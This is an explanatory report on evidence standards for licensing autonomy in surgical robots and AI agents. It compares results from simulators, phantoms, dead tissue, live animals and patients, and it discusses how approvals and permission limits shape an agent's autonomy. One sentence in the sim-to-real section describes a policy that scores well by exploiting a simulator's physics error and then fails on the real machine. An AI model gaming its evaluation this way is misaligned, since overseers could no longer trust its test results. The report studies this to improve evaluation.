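# How Much Evidence from Simulated Environments Should License Autonomous Deployment

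## What does it mean to license autonomy on simulated evidence?

An autonomous surgical robot carries out part of an operation without a surgeon directing each movement. Engineers test such robots on software models, plastic organs, dead tissue and live animals before using them on patients. *SRT-H* (2025), by Kim, Chen and colleagues, reports that a robot succeeded on all eight dead pig gallbladders it was given. Someone must then decide whether such a robot may operate on a patient, and the eight results are compatible with different judgements. The team called its result a milestone toward clinical deployment. *Robot surgery on humans could be trialled within decade* (The Morning, 2025) reports that John McGrath, who chairs NHS England's robotics steering committee, was impressed but thought clinical use was still a long way off, because dead organs do not test how a robot copes with a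 breathing patient, running blood, smoke or fluid on the camera lens.

A licence here is a decision by a regulator, a company or a user to let a system act with a stated degree of autonomy. Examples include a government approving a system, a hospital allowing a robot to suture unaided, and a person ticking a box that lets a program send emails without asking.

### Simulated and target environments

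The target environment is the place and conditions in which the system will operate, and a simulated environment is any stand-in for it. Engineers often use "simulation" only for software. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines it as a computational approximation of the real world and states that no simulator is perfect because each one relies on simplified models.

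Physical and animal tests also use stand-ins for human patients. A phantom, which is an artificial model of a body part, may have the right shape and roughly the right stiffness, but it usually has no blood supply. A dead organ has real tissue but no circulation. A live pig breathes and bleeds, and researchers favour pigs because their organs resemble ours in shape and size (Cosmos, *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*), but their anatomy still differs from a human's. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already use the word "model" in this broad sense. *Advancing Regulatory Science With Computational Modeling for Medical Devices* (Morrison, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2018) lists four kinds of model behind decisions on devices: animal, bench, computational and human. The list includes clinical trials, which is reasonable because their participants stand in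 for later patients.

A stand-in should be judged by which features of the target it reproduces. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) grades surgical test environments on that basis. Its five grades range from a training phantom for hand–eye coordination to soft tissue that changes shape as the robot works, such as a living body with all its motions. Each grade from the third up can include realistic phantoms, dead tissue and living tissue.

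A test stage is one step in a series of tests, each closer to real use than the last. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) went from a physics simulator to dead rabbit tissue and then to live rabbits. In the live rabbits, their robot completed three of four appendectomies, with a surgeon selecting each phase. A live rabbit would be the target environment for a veterinary robot, but it is another simulation for a robot meant for people.

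The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system performs in a simulated environment and how it performs in the target. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap, and they write it for a policy π, the learned program that turns what a robot observes into actions:

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here J is the policy's expected score in each environment. They use "reality gap" only for the difference between the environments themselves, which can be large when the gap in scores is small, and vice versa. A robust policy may do equally well in a crude simulator and in reality. Another may score highly in a very good simulator by exploiting one small error in its physics, and then fail on the real machine. So a realistic-looking test does not establish that the gap in scores is small. The formula also takes an absolute value, so it treats a system that does worse in reality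 than in testing the same as one that does better. A licensing decision has to distinguish between them, because the first may hurt someone and the second may never get its licence.

### The scale of surgical autonomy

A licence has to state how much the system may do by itself. *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed the autonomy scale that surgical robotics now uses, modelled on the one for self-driving cars.

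| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands | A remote-controlled robot that scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control while the robot guides or assists | "Virtual fixtures" that constrain where an instrument can move |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task and the robot performs it | The surgeon marks where a running suture should go and the robot sews it |
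| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, the surgeon chooses or approves, the robot carries it out | TSolution One, which plans a joint operation for the individual patient and mills the bone while the surgeon watches |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | None in use; Yang and colleagues compare it to a trainee surgeon |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human | None; "science fiction" in 2017 |

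Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) adapted the scale to devices reviewed by the FDA in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, and found none at level 4 or 5 among the 49 robots they identified. Their version defines the upper levels more precisely. At level 4, the surgeon approves a plan the robot has chosen, and the robot must be able to finish even if the surgeon never intervenes, while at level 5 the robot needs no approval.

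They also moved the bottom of the scale. Level 0 in their version means no robot, so a purely remote-controlled machine is at level 1. Both usages appear in the literature. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues) puts the da Vinci, the best-known remote-controlled surgical robot, at level 0, whereas *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes today's surgical robots as working at level 1. A robot's appearance does not indicate its level. In 2026, surgeons operated on two pigs by remotely controlling humanoid robots (ABC News, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026), which is level 0 on the original scale and level 1 on the newer one. Because the number alone is ambiguous, a licence also needs to state what the human still does.

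The number does not measure risk either. Lee and colleagues note that risk depends on the procedure, and a level 3 robot that harvests hair follicles can do less damage than a level 1 robot near the aorta. But as autonomy rises, test results become less reliable as a guide to behavior in untested conditions. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish "automatic" machines, which behave predictably and fail when conditions shift too far, from "autonomous" ones, which make a new plan. A tester can largely work out in advance what an automatic machine will do, but has not yet seen the plan an autonomous machine will make in unfamiliar conditions.

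High autonomy also makes it unclear who should issue the licence. The FDA regulates devices and leaves the medical profession to regulate the practice of medicine, but a level 5 robot would be practising medicine. Yang and colleagues suggest that the FDA certify the robot's design and the medical establishment license the "robotic surgeon" as it licenses human surgeons.

### What more autonomy means for an AI agent

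An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using software tools, such as those for searching the web, running code, editing files and filling in forms. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers let it operate without user involvement. The paper grades autonomy from 1 to 5 by the user's role, which is operator at level 1, then collaborator, consultant, approver and, at level 5, observer. Autonomy is separate from capability, so a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and even a program that only does sums has a good deal if it runs in the background unwatched.

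One way a user or company can grant an agent more autonomy is to require fewer approvals. This is easy to count, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures the share of tasks an agent completes with no more than a set number of human interventions. But the count can overstate human oversight. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve requests as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its configuration states. The paper proposes measuring how long people take to approve requests, how often they edit or reject them, and whether they catch wrong proposals that testers have planted.

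Giving an agent wider permissions is another way to extend its autonomy. Feng and colleagues would class an agent's range of tools as "agency" rather than autonomy, but whoever grants a licence takes on the added risk either way. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that helps run laboratory experiments. One switch also lets it register sample plates and submit single runs to an instrument. For a longer campaign, a human approves the objective, method, candidate samples and budget once, and the agent then works within them. It cannot approve a campaign or delete records.

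Time is also a factor. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports an overnight session that started when the software detected that its user had been away for over 30 minutes. The agent had no assigned task, so it chose its own under a policy that allowed inspection, reports, tool-building and reversible local maintenance, but prohibited payments, outside publication and destructive changes to the system.

Companies already sell agents that work this way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 products, six of which have agents that can start work when an email arrives or a database changes and carry it out without human involvement. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes agents for scientific computing, is stricter, with the motto "Autonomy must follow evidence". Its agents may read files and edit the user's own workflow freely, but a human must approve every job submission. Lifting that rule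 for a class of actions would require evidence that the agent performs them reliably without correction.

### Two ways to get the decision wrong

Whoever decides whether to license autonomy can err by approving an unsafe system or by refusing a useful one. The people harmed by an unsafe system can be identified, as can the date of the harm, but nobody can name those who waited too long for an operation, or never had it, because a useful system was refused. Nelson and colleagues cite a projected shortage of 13,000 to 86,000 surgeons in the United States by 2036 and argue that autonomous robots could extend care to places that lack specialists. Their argument should be discounted somewhat because they build such robots, and it also depends on the robots working. Their own model was the only one they evaluated that could finish a structured suturing test from end to end, and it did so in 25%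 of trials. Stricter review also costs more. Yang and colleagues quote a survey that put the average cost of bringing a device to the US market at $31 million by the FDA's lighter route and $94 million by its most stringent one, though a trade association with an interest in lighter rules published it.

A little arithmetic shows how the errors pull against each other. Let p be the probability, given the test results, that the system is unsafe. Let H be the harm from licensing an unsafe system and B the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. Licensing has the lower expected cost when

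pH < (1 − p)B, or equivalently p < B / (B + H).

If the harm is 99 times the benefit, p must be below 1%. A surgeon who can stop the robot at once makes H smaller, so a licence for supervised use can rest on weaker evidence than one for unsupervised use. The formula is crude because it ignores that the patient who is harmed may not be among those who benefit. But it shows that requiring a higher score on the same test reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Reducing both requires a test that better distinguishes safe systems from unsafe ones.

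Testing a system in its target environment would give the best evidence, but the surgeon who first uses a new surgical robot on a patient has to rely on evidence from elsewhere. Even later, no ethics committee would let a team cut a patient's artery to see how the robot responds. Morrison and colleagues point out that developers can use computer models to test a device in hundreds of thousands of relevant cases, compared with hundreds in a clinical study, and can cover children and people with rare diseases without exposing them to harm. Developers of AI agents have similar reasons to keep early tests away from live payment systems and other people's data.

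Even so, the stand-ins are not sufficient. *Advancing Public Health Using Regulatory Science*, an account of research at the FDA's centre for biological products, notes that non-clinical studies can identify candidates that should never reach human trials, but some products' problems appear only in clinical testing or after they go on sale.

### Can do it, does it reliably, fails safely

People use a result such as "100% success" to support three claims that each need a different kind of evidence: that the system can do the task, that it does so reliably, and that it fails safely.

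A handful of successes is enough to show that a system can do a task, provided that passing the test means the system would also succeed in the real world. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that counts a robot's insertion as successful because the part reached the right depth, even though it would not have held in a real fixture. Similarly, a surgical clip that holds on a dead artery might not hold on a living one, where blood pressure pushes against it.

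Reliability is how often the system succeeds across all the conditions it will meet, and long tasks make it hard to achieve. If each step of a 17-step operation independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole operation succeeds only about 84% of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page that longer procedures are more likely to fail, and they trained their robot to recover from small, non-critical mistakes such as a missed grasp.

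That ability to recover is some evidence of safe failure, but a missed grasp is much less serious than a torn artery, and an unbroken run of successes includes no failed operations to examine. Testers have to cause the failures themselves, which they can do only in a simulated environment. They also have to test the person who would take over. Nagy and Haidegger note that from level 3 upward a robot must recognise an unexpected event and either deal with it or hand over to the surgeon, so its reaction time becomes important. For AI agents, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* would measure whether the hand-over triggers when it should, how long the person takes to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. An agent that works overnight may have nobody awake to take over. Limiting it to reversible actions, as in the *GenericAgent* session, partly solves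 this problem, because a person can undo the damage in the morning even if the agent never detected it.

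## What does each stage of testing show about an autonomous surgical robot?

Each stage of testing a surgical robot adds something the previous stage lacked, which makes new kinds of failure possible. Most projects stop well before testing on patients. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon, mostly by steering the camera. Of these, 62% used phantoms, 19% used software and 19% used ex vivo tissue (tissue from a dead animal or removed from a body), which leaves none that used live animals.

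### Software simulators

A simulator is useful mainly because it allows so many trials. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, and it needs far more failed attempts than any team could make on animals. Before anyone builds a test rig, engineers can also discard policies that collide with things or never reach the target. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, reviewed 220 studies and found that most of the evidence still came from simulation. Only seven studies paired simulated results with results on a physical robot, and the apparent gap between the two depended a good deal on what the team measured. Success rates ranged from 10 percentage points better on the physical robot to 50 points worse, while mean position errors differed by at most 0.61 mm.

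Simulation can also fail to show how much a component matters. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to take a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. On a phantom, with no further training, the arm grasped the retractor in 90% of 50 presentations and kept the tissue retracted at the handoff in 78%. The team then compared ten versions of the policy, some with parts of the design removed, over 1,200 simulated and real trials. In simulation, grasp rates stayed between 80% and 96% whatever the team removed, so those results alone gave little reason to keep the mask that marks the instrument in the camera image. On the real robot, removing only that mask cut grasps to 22% and successful holds to 12%.

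Some newer simulators are learned models that generate the scene instead of calculating it from physical laws, and their physics can go visibly wrong. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses one to test policies for gallbladder surgery. If a physical anomaly directly affects the outcome of a run, the person scoring it records a failure, so a policy gets no credit for a clip that stays on only because of a glitch. This rule doesn't help with errors that look plausible, such as a duct that is slightly too stiff, and finding those requires tests on a physical object.

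### Phantoms

Phantom tests use a real camera and real motors on a physical object, and a team can repeat nearly the same case many times and disturb it on purpose. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) is the most useful example because its developers published figures from tests on both phantoms and live pigs. STAR performs intestinal anastomosis, sewing two cut ends of bowel back together. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), it worked laparoscopically, through small openings in the abdominal wall. The robot measures the tissue with a 3D camera, proposes two suture plans and sews the one the operator picks, which fits level 3 on the autonomy scale. After each stitch it checks the tissue again, and if anything has moved more than 3 mm, it prompts the operator to start a new plan.

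For the phantom test, the team fixed artificial bowel to a platform that moved 3 mm, 14 times a minute, to imitate breathing. They set each of five samples at a different angle, and three times during the sewing they deformed the tissue by loosening and retightening the threads that held it. STAR placed 118 stitches, 83% correctly at the first attempt. An operator had to adjust the robot's position 20 times, 12 of them at the corners of the bowel, which were hard for the tool to reach. STAR made 0.17 false starts per stitch, compared with 0.44 for surgeons using a da Vinci and about one for surgeons using ordinary laparoscopic instruments on the same kind of phantom. STAR also spaced its stitches more evenly, but it took 55 minutes on average, compared with 32 for the da Vinci surgeons.

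Phantom tests can also show which skills a robot has and which it lacks. *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) describes a single policy trained on 235 demonstrations to steer a surgical camera on request. The policy succeeded every time at three of its six behaviours (focusing, giving an overview and stopping) and 80% of the time at finding or following an instrument's tip. It levelled the horizon in only half its attempts.

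Even methods for the same job can differ in how well their phantom results carry over to a living body. STAR places its stitches when the bowel stops moving between breaths, so it needs software that detects the pause. Saeidi and colleagues tested a neural network for this at three distances and eleven angles, and it was right 91.5% of the time on the phantom and 90% of the time on images from four live pigs. A conventional method, which measures movement between video frames, fell from 76% on the phantom to 58% on the pig images. The network probably did nearly as well on the pig images because the team had trained it on more than 9,000 examples from operations on live pigs before testing it on the phantom.

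### Dead animal organs

Dead animal organs are real tissue, which stretches, tears and varies between animals. Kim and colleagues used them to test SRT-H on the part of gallbladder removal in which a surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery.

SRT-H learned by imitation from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. The upper level of its policy plans in ordinary language, and the lower level turns the instructions into movements. The upper level produces both an instruction for the current task and a corrective one, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also sets a flag to choose which one the lower level receives. To teach the corrections, Kim and colleagues deliberately put the robot into bad positions and demonstrated how to recover and finish the task.

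The robot's eight successes, all on gallbladders it had not encountered in training, are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per procedure, or roughly 48 times over 136 steps. In one case, the clip applier moved toward both tubes at once, and the upper level redirected it to a single tube. That mistake might never occur in a simulator or phantom with two neatly separated tubes. But dead tissue makes recovering from mistakes look easier than it would be in a patient. If the gripper slips off a dead artery, the robot can simply try again, whereas a slip on a living one may start a bleed that hides the target.

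Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* also reports that the robot still succeeded when the team changed its starting position and coloured the tissue with a blood-like dye. The dye was a fair test of the robot's vision, because nothing in the training data looked like it, but it didn't test how the robot handles bleeding, since dye on a dead organ does not keep flowing.

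SRT-H also did not remove a gallbladder, which requires separating the organ from the liver after the clipping and cutting. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of that step on dead pig livers, with one robot arm stretching the gallbladder and the other cutting along its edge. The researchers trained their vision software to recognise the exposed "liver bed" as a separate category, so that it could keep track of the boundary after several rounds of cutting. A robot that did the whole operation would need both skills, and would have to start the dissection from whatever state its own clipping and cutting had left, which separate tests of the two steps do not cover.

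### Human cadavers

A human cadaver lets researchers test a robot on human anatomy, which a pig cannot. O'Sullivan, Leonard and colleagues (2020), in *Operational framework and training standard requirements for AI-empowered robotic surgery*, point out that surgeons still use cadavers to verify techniques before operating on living patients, and they argue that autonomous robots need the same access. One of their reasons is that the paths of arteries vary between people, enough to challenge many anatomists. A robot that has learned its anatomy from pigs or an idealised model could therefore clip the wrong vessel, and a cadaver test can catch that error. Researchers also have more freedom to use fluorescent tracers that are not approved for living people, because toxicity doesn't matter in a cadaver.

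The drawbacks of cadavers come from their lack of circulation. A tracer cannot reach a hidden organ unless a pump replaces the heart, and O'Sullivan and colleagues expect that to work only with fat-soluble tracers. The arteries do not pulse and the bowel does not move. Their paper is a proposal and reports no results from robots. Developers seem to skip cadaver testing more than any other stage. The STAR team went from phantoms and dead pig tissue to live pigs, and SRT-H has so far worked on pig organs. If developers skip cadavers, their robot will first operate on real human tissue in a patient.

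### Live animals

In a live animal, a surgical robot has to deal with breathing, bleeding, swelling and healing together. Shademan, Decker and colleagues (2016), in *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery*, reported that an earlier version of STAR sewed bowel better than expert surgeons did, both in dead pig tissue and in living pigs. Its stitches were more consistent and the joins resisted leaks better. But the conditions were favourable, because this was open surgery and the team held the bowel steady outside the body, where breathing had little effect. *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, by Strickland, reports that people helped in about 40% of the trials. Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher at the University of Washington, called the work a breakthrough but noted that humans had placed the fluorescent tags the robot steered by, and that surgeons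 often do this job in seconds with staplers.

In the 2022 experiments, the bowel hung inside the abdomen and moved with the pig's breathing. Saeidi and colleagues' figures allow a direct comparison between the pig and phantom tests.

| STAR in 2022 | Phantom bowel | Live pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Samples or animals | 5 | 4 |
| Stitches | 118 | 86 |
| Correct at first attempt | 83% | 66% |
| Average manual correction | 3.1 mm | 3.85 mm |
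| Largest manual correction | 6.0 mm | 8.15 mm |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 62 minutes |

The share of stitches that needed a person's help doubled, from 17% on the phantom to 34% in pigs. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the increase to several causes. The pigs differed in size, which affected where the instruments could enter and what they could reach. The threads suspending the bowel pulled on flexible skin, so the tissue moved more. Gas leaked from the inflated abdomen, the entry ports bent the tool, and swollen bowel sometimes did not fit in the tool's jaw. A better phantom could have included some of these problems, such as the bending at the port, but swelling would be harder to imitate.

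The results also varied widely between animals. The operator corrected 4 of 24 stitches in one pig, which is as good as the phantom result, and 11 of 24 in another. Stitches in the same pig share its anatomy and swelling, so the effective sample size is much closer to 4, the number of pigs, than to 86, the number of stitches.

The phantom and live-animal results are hard to compare directly because the team reduced the robot's autonomy for the live tests. To protect the pigs, an operator fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and approved each firing of the needle, and the robot moved under tighter speed limits. These precautions may have prevented some errors, but they may also have raised the error count, since a person who inspects every stitch before the needle fires will notice more bad ones. Either way, the live test is evidence about a more closely supervised robot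 than the one in the phantom test.

The robot's lead over surgeons also shrank in the live experiments. On the phantom, surgeons with ordinary laparoscopic instruments had six times as many false starts per stitch as STAR. In the live experiments, the robot's rate was 0.34 and the surgeon's was 0.43. The live comparison rests on one surgeon and one pig, partly because the team wanted to limit the number of animals and partly because the hospital reserved its da Vinci for human patients. Still, the phantom may have been unusually awkward for people, in which case outperforming surgeons on it is weaker evidence of the robot's skill than it appears.

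Testing in live pigs was also the first stage that could show whether the robot's joins healed. All four pigs lived through the planned week, and under the microscope their tissue looked no different from that of the pig a surgeon had sewn. The pressure tests, which the team stopped at 1.2 psi to preserve the samples, were less reassuring. The surgeon's join and two of the robot's reached that limit, but the robot's other two leaked at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi and colleagues report that the robot's average, 0.69 psi, is consistent with their earlier open surgery, and conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on leaks. With only one control animal, nobody can tell whether a surgeon would do better than two weak joins in four, which a regulator would want to know.

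STAR's live results came from a version that still relied on fluorescent markers people had placed on the corners of the bowel. Saeidi and colleagues acknowledge that such markers are hard to get approved for long-term implantation, so they also trained a neural network to find the corners without them. They took 50 frames from a 45-second video of one phantom, trained the network on every other frame and tested it on the rest. Each test frame therefore came less than a second after a training frame of the same object, which made the test about as easy as it could be.

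Long and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator called SurRoL, then transferred them to a real robot with no further training, according to an announcement from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK). The system uses only images from the surgical camera, without markers. In 2025 the team reported that the system had performed three assistive tasks in a live animal: holding tissue back, picking up gauze and clipping a blood vessel. CUHK presents the robot as a possible third hand for the surgeon. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so it supports the claim that the system can do these tasks but doesn't show how reliably it does them.

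A result in a live animal also applies mainly to the part of the body where the robot operated. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* calls STAR the most advanced preclinical example of autonomous assistance, yet expects autonomy to come late to chest surgery, where organs shift with each breath and the great vessels are close by. The animals are also usually healthy. In the STAR experiments, a surgeon cut through a loop of the pig's bowel for the robot to sew, whereas a patient who needs this operation may have a tumour, inflammation or scars from earlier surgery.

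### Patients

Some robots already act autonomously on patients in narrow settings. Shahid and colleagues name three FDA-cleared systems at level 3: TSolution One for joints, ARTAS iX for hair and iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 for the prostate. A fourth robot, AquaBeam, is at level 2 because it removes prostate tissue according to a plan the surgeon defines. Strickland notes that bones and heads have the advantage of being easy to hold in place.

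Learned policies for soft tissue have not reached this stage. Shahid and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 and found no report of a policy trained by reinforcement learning operating autonomously in a living human. That finding does not cover imitation learning, the method used to train SRT-H, but SRT-H's reported tests used only dead organs. Some news coverage suggests otherwise. MedTech Spectrum called the Hong Kong experiment the "world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery", although it was done on an animal. The operation reported in Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* (2026) was also on an animal. Shahid and colleagues also found that fewer than 3% of applied studies reported explicit safety constraints on the policy, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulation. This makes early use in patients hard to justify,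 even when success rates are high.

The first operation on a patient would be the robot's first test on human anatomy, living tissue and disease together. It would also add a surgeon ready to take over, so the outcome would reflect any interventions by the surgeon as well as the robot's skill.

Surgeons and research methodologists published the IDEAL framework for evaluating surgical innovations in 2009. Its stages are Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. In the Idea stage, a surgeon tries the innovation on one patient or a few and reports the results, including failures. In Development, a small number of surgeons treat a short series of patients while still changing the technique, and they report every case and every change in order. In Exploration, more surgeons at more hospitals define the procedure precisely, measure how long it takes to learn and collect the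 data needed to design a trial. In Assessment, researchers compare the innovation with standard treatment, in a randomised trial if possible. In Long-term study, they use registries to find harms that are rare or slow to appear. Later versions of the framework add a stage 0 for laboratory and animal work, which is where STAR, SRT-H and the Hong Kong system all belong.

The IDEAL recommendations for surgical robots follow the same sequence. Besides the robot itself, evaluators should study how the surgical team works with it, how surgeons learn to use it and what it costs, and later pool data from routine operations. A learned policy doesn't fit easily with IDEAL's requirement that surgeons settle on a stable technique before the randomised trial. A developer can retrain a policy at any time, and the retrained policy may behave differently in cases it used to handle well. On a strict reading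 of IDEAL, the developer would have to report each retraining as a change to the procedure, and the earlier operations would count for less as evidence.

### Whether the stages form a single order

The usual sequence implies that each stage includes everything in the one before and adds something. The table shows where this breaks down.

| Stage | Real tissue | Human anatomy | Blood flow and breathing | Disease | Repeatable cases |
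|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | No | Modelled | Modelled, if at all | Modelled, if at all | Exactly |
| Phantom | No | Moulded | Imitated, if at all | Moulded, if at all | Closely |
| Dead animal organ | Yes | No | No | Seldom | No |
| Human cadaver | Yes | Yes | No, though a pump can imitate blood flow | Sometimes | No |
| Live animal | Yes | No | Yes | Seldom | No |
| Patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |

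A live pig has working circulation and a human cadaver has human anatomy, so neither is closer to a patient overall. The cadaver is the better test for a robot whose main danger is clipping the wrong artery, and the pig is better for one that has to sew moving bowel.

The name of a testing stage doesn't reliably tell readers what conditions a test included. In 2022, STAR was tested on a phantom that moved as if it were breathing, while SRT-H was tested on real gallbladders outside a living animal, with no breathing motion. In 2016, the STAR team sewed the bowel of live pigs but held it steady outside the body, so the later phantom was the harder test of coping with breathing motion. A licensing decision should therefore rest on a list of the specific conditions the robot has met, and "tested in vivo" is too broad to be one of them.

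Early stages of testing remain useful after a robot passes a late one, because rare and extreme conditions are easiest to arrange where the tissue is least realistic. Saeidi and colleagues, for example, checked their breathing detector on a phantom in 165 combinations of distance, angle and breathing cycle. Using that many pigs for the same check would be impractical.

Some failures happen only when two conditions occur together. For example, a patient may have an artery in an unusual place, and it will bleed if the robot nicks it. A robot could pass tests on cadavers, whose arteries don't bleed, and on pigs, whose arteries don't take that course, and still first encounter this combination in a patient. A simulator or a phantom with pumped fluid could include both conditions, but only if someone had thought to build that case.

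## How well did a simulator predict surgery on live animals?

Few teams have taken one project from software through dead tissue to live animals. Yee and colleagues did so with rabbit appendectomies and published numbers for each stage, so readers can compare the simulator's results with those from the later stages.

The robot has two general-purpose arms that hold ordinary laparoscopic instruments, each inserted through a port in the abdomen. The policy learned by imitating surgeons who operated by hand with sensors on the instrument shafts. For the early stages, two surgeons recorded 533 attempts on two rabbit cadavers, totaling 74 minutes. A depth camera filmed the organs from above, and the team used the footage to build a simulator with six soft organs.

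### Choosing among 31 designs

The team used the simulator to compare 31 policy designs. The designs differed, among other things, in the network that processed the camera image, how much of that network the team retrained, and how often the robot replanned. Each design ran for 16 episodes of 15 seconds. If an instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its port, the episode ended as a safety violation.

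Safety alone was not enough to judge a policy, because a policy that does nothing never violates the port constraint. One large pretrained model for medical robots violated it in only 12% of episodes, but none of its 24 saved versions closed a jaw on the tissue. Yee and colleagues therefore counted "full approaches", in which the robot lifted the appendix, reached the cutting site and closed its jaws on the tissue without a violation.

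The winning design made a full approach in 13 of 16 episodes and violated the port in the other three. It used a general-purpose image network called DINOv3 and retrained only the network's last processing block. With no blocks retrained, the same network had one violation but made seven full approaches.

### Why prediction error was misleading

Developers can compare policies with less effort, and without a simulator, by keeping some recordings out of training, having each policy predict what the surgeon did next, and averaging the errors. Yee and colleagues also calculated this average error, but it indicated the wrong direction for the effect of retraining more blocks.

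| Blocks retrained | Prediction error | Simulated violations | Full approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |

A developer who chose by prediction error would have picked the last row, which has the most violations and the fewest full approaches. In another comparison, the team changed how often the robot replanned. The policy plans 16 small movements at a time, and the winning design carried out three before replanning. When the same network replanned after every movement, violations rose from 19% to 69%. Its prediction error stayed at 0.148 because that error is measured without regard to how the robot links one prediction to the next.

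The recordings contain only situations that a surgeon got into, but a policy's small mistakes can lead it into others, where its next mistake may be larger. Some failures can't appear in such recordings. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared prediction error with the results of 930 runs in which a low-cost robot arm tried to pick up a ball. The type of policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs, mostly because the arm never left its resting position, whereas the human demonstrator had always moved in the recordings used for that study.

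Part of that reversal came from scoring different policies over different lengths of movement. But two policies that Cowling scored over the same length succeeded in 38% and 73% of runs despite nearly equal errors. Prediction error was still informative about one of these policies once its arm had started moving, so it is useful as a check on learning.

Cowling's study matters here because the violations in the table above are all simulated. Yee and colleagues ran only the winning design on the real arms, so nobody knows whether the design with four retrained blocks would have been dangerous on them. In their results, prediction error and the simulator gave conflicting results, and the main reason to trust the simulator is that prediction error has also failed when checked against real robots.

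### From the simulator to the cadaver and the live rabbits

| | Simulator | Real arms, rabbit cadaver | Live rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained on cadavers | Trained on cadavers | Retrained on live rabbits |
| Amount of testing | 16 episodes of up to 15 seconds | 15 sessions, about 18 minutes | 3 completed runs, 66 seconds |
| Who identified the phase | The simulator, perfectly | Software watching the video | The surgeon |
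| Port violations | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest distance from the port | Over 10 mm | 0.23 mm | 0.84 mm |

Eighteen minutes equals 72 simulated episodes. At the simulator's rate, the real arms should have had 13 or 14 violations, but they had none. The simulator greatly overestimated the violation rate for this design, at least under the conditions on the rig. The live runs are much weaker evidence about its accuracy because they add up to only between four and five episodes. Even if the simulator's rate were exactly right, that many episodes would have about a 40% chance of producing no violations.

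*Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (Oh, Yee and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator in detail. Some of the simulator's weaknesses could distort a violation rate. The team took the stiffness of the organs from the literature, and the simulated grasp cannot slip or tear the tissue. When they reproduced a surgeon's real lifts, the simulated appendix ended up 11.8 mm from where it should have been. Assuming the tissue didn't move at all gave an error of 14.2 mm, and assuming it moved rigidly with the instrument gave an error of only 5.9 mm.

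When the instrument's jaws closed, a software fault attached the tissue to them as if the tissue were still in its resting position. The tissue then snapped back and dragged the instrument 13 mm from its port, far enough to count as a violation. The team fixed this fault, but similar ones could make a safe policy look unsafe.

The scoring rule also has a large effect on success rates. Oh and colleagues rescored 576 simulated runs with different definitions of a closed cutter, and the number that passed ranged from 0 to 62. Under the strictest definition, only 5 of 522 human demonstrations would have passed. A simulated success rate is of little use to a regulator unless the developer also justifies the scoring rule.

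The real arms' clean record also needs a qualification, concerning the third row of the table. The policy's input covers only the last 0.2 seconds, so it needs a separate signal for whether to approach the appendix, lift it, approach with the cutter or cut. In the main simulator runs, this signal came from the simulator's internal state, which is always right. In the real system, it was meant to come from software that analyzed the video.

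That software failed on the cadaver, jumping to the final phase after a median of 10.6 seconds, although the sessions averaged more than a minute. The robot was therefore instructed to cut for most of its 18 minutes, and may have had less opportunity to push against the ports than in a properly sequenced operation. In the live rabbits, the surgeon set the phase by pressing a key. The software ran in parallel, and its output matched the surgeon's choice on 24.6% of steps, about what random guessing among four phases would achieve.

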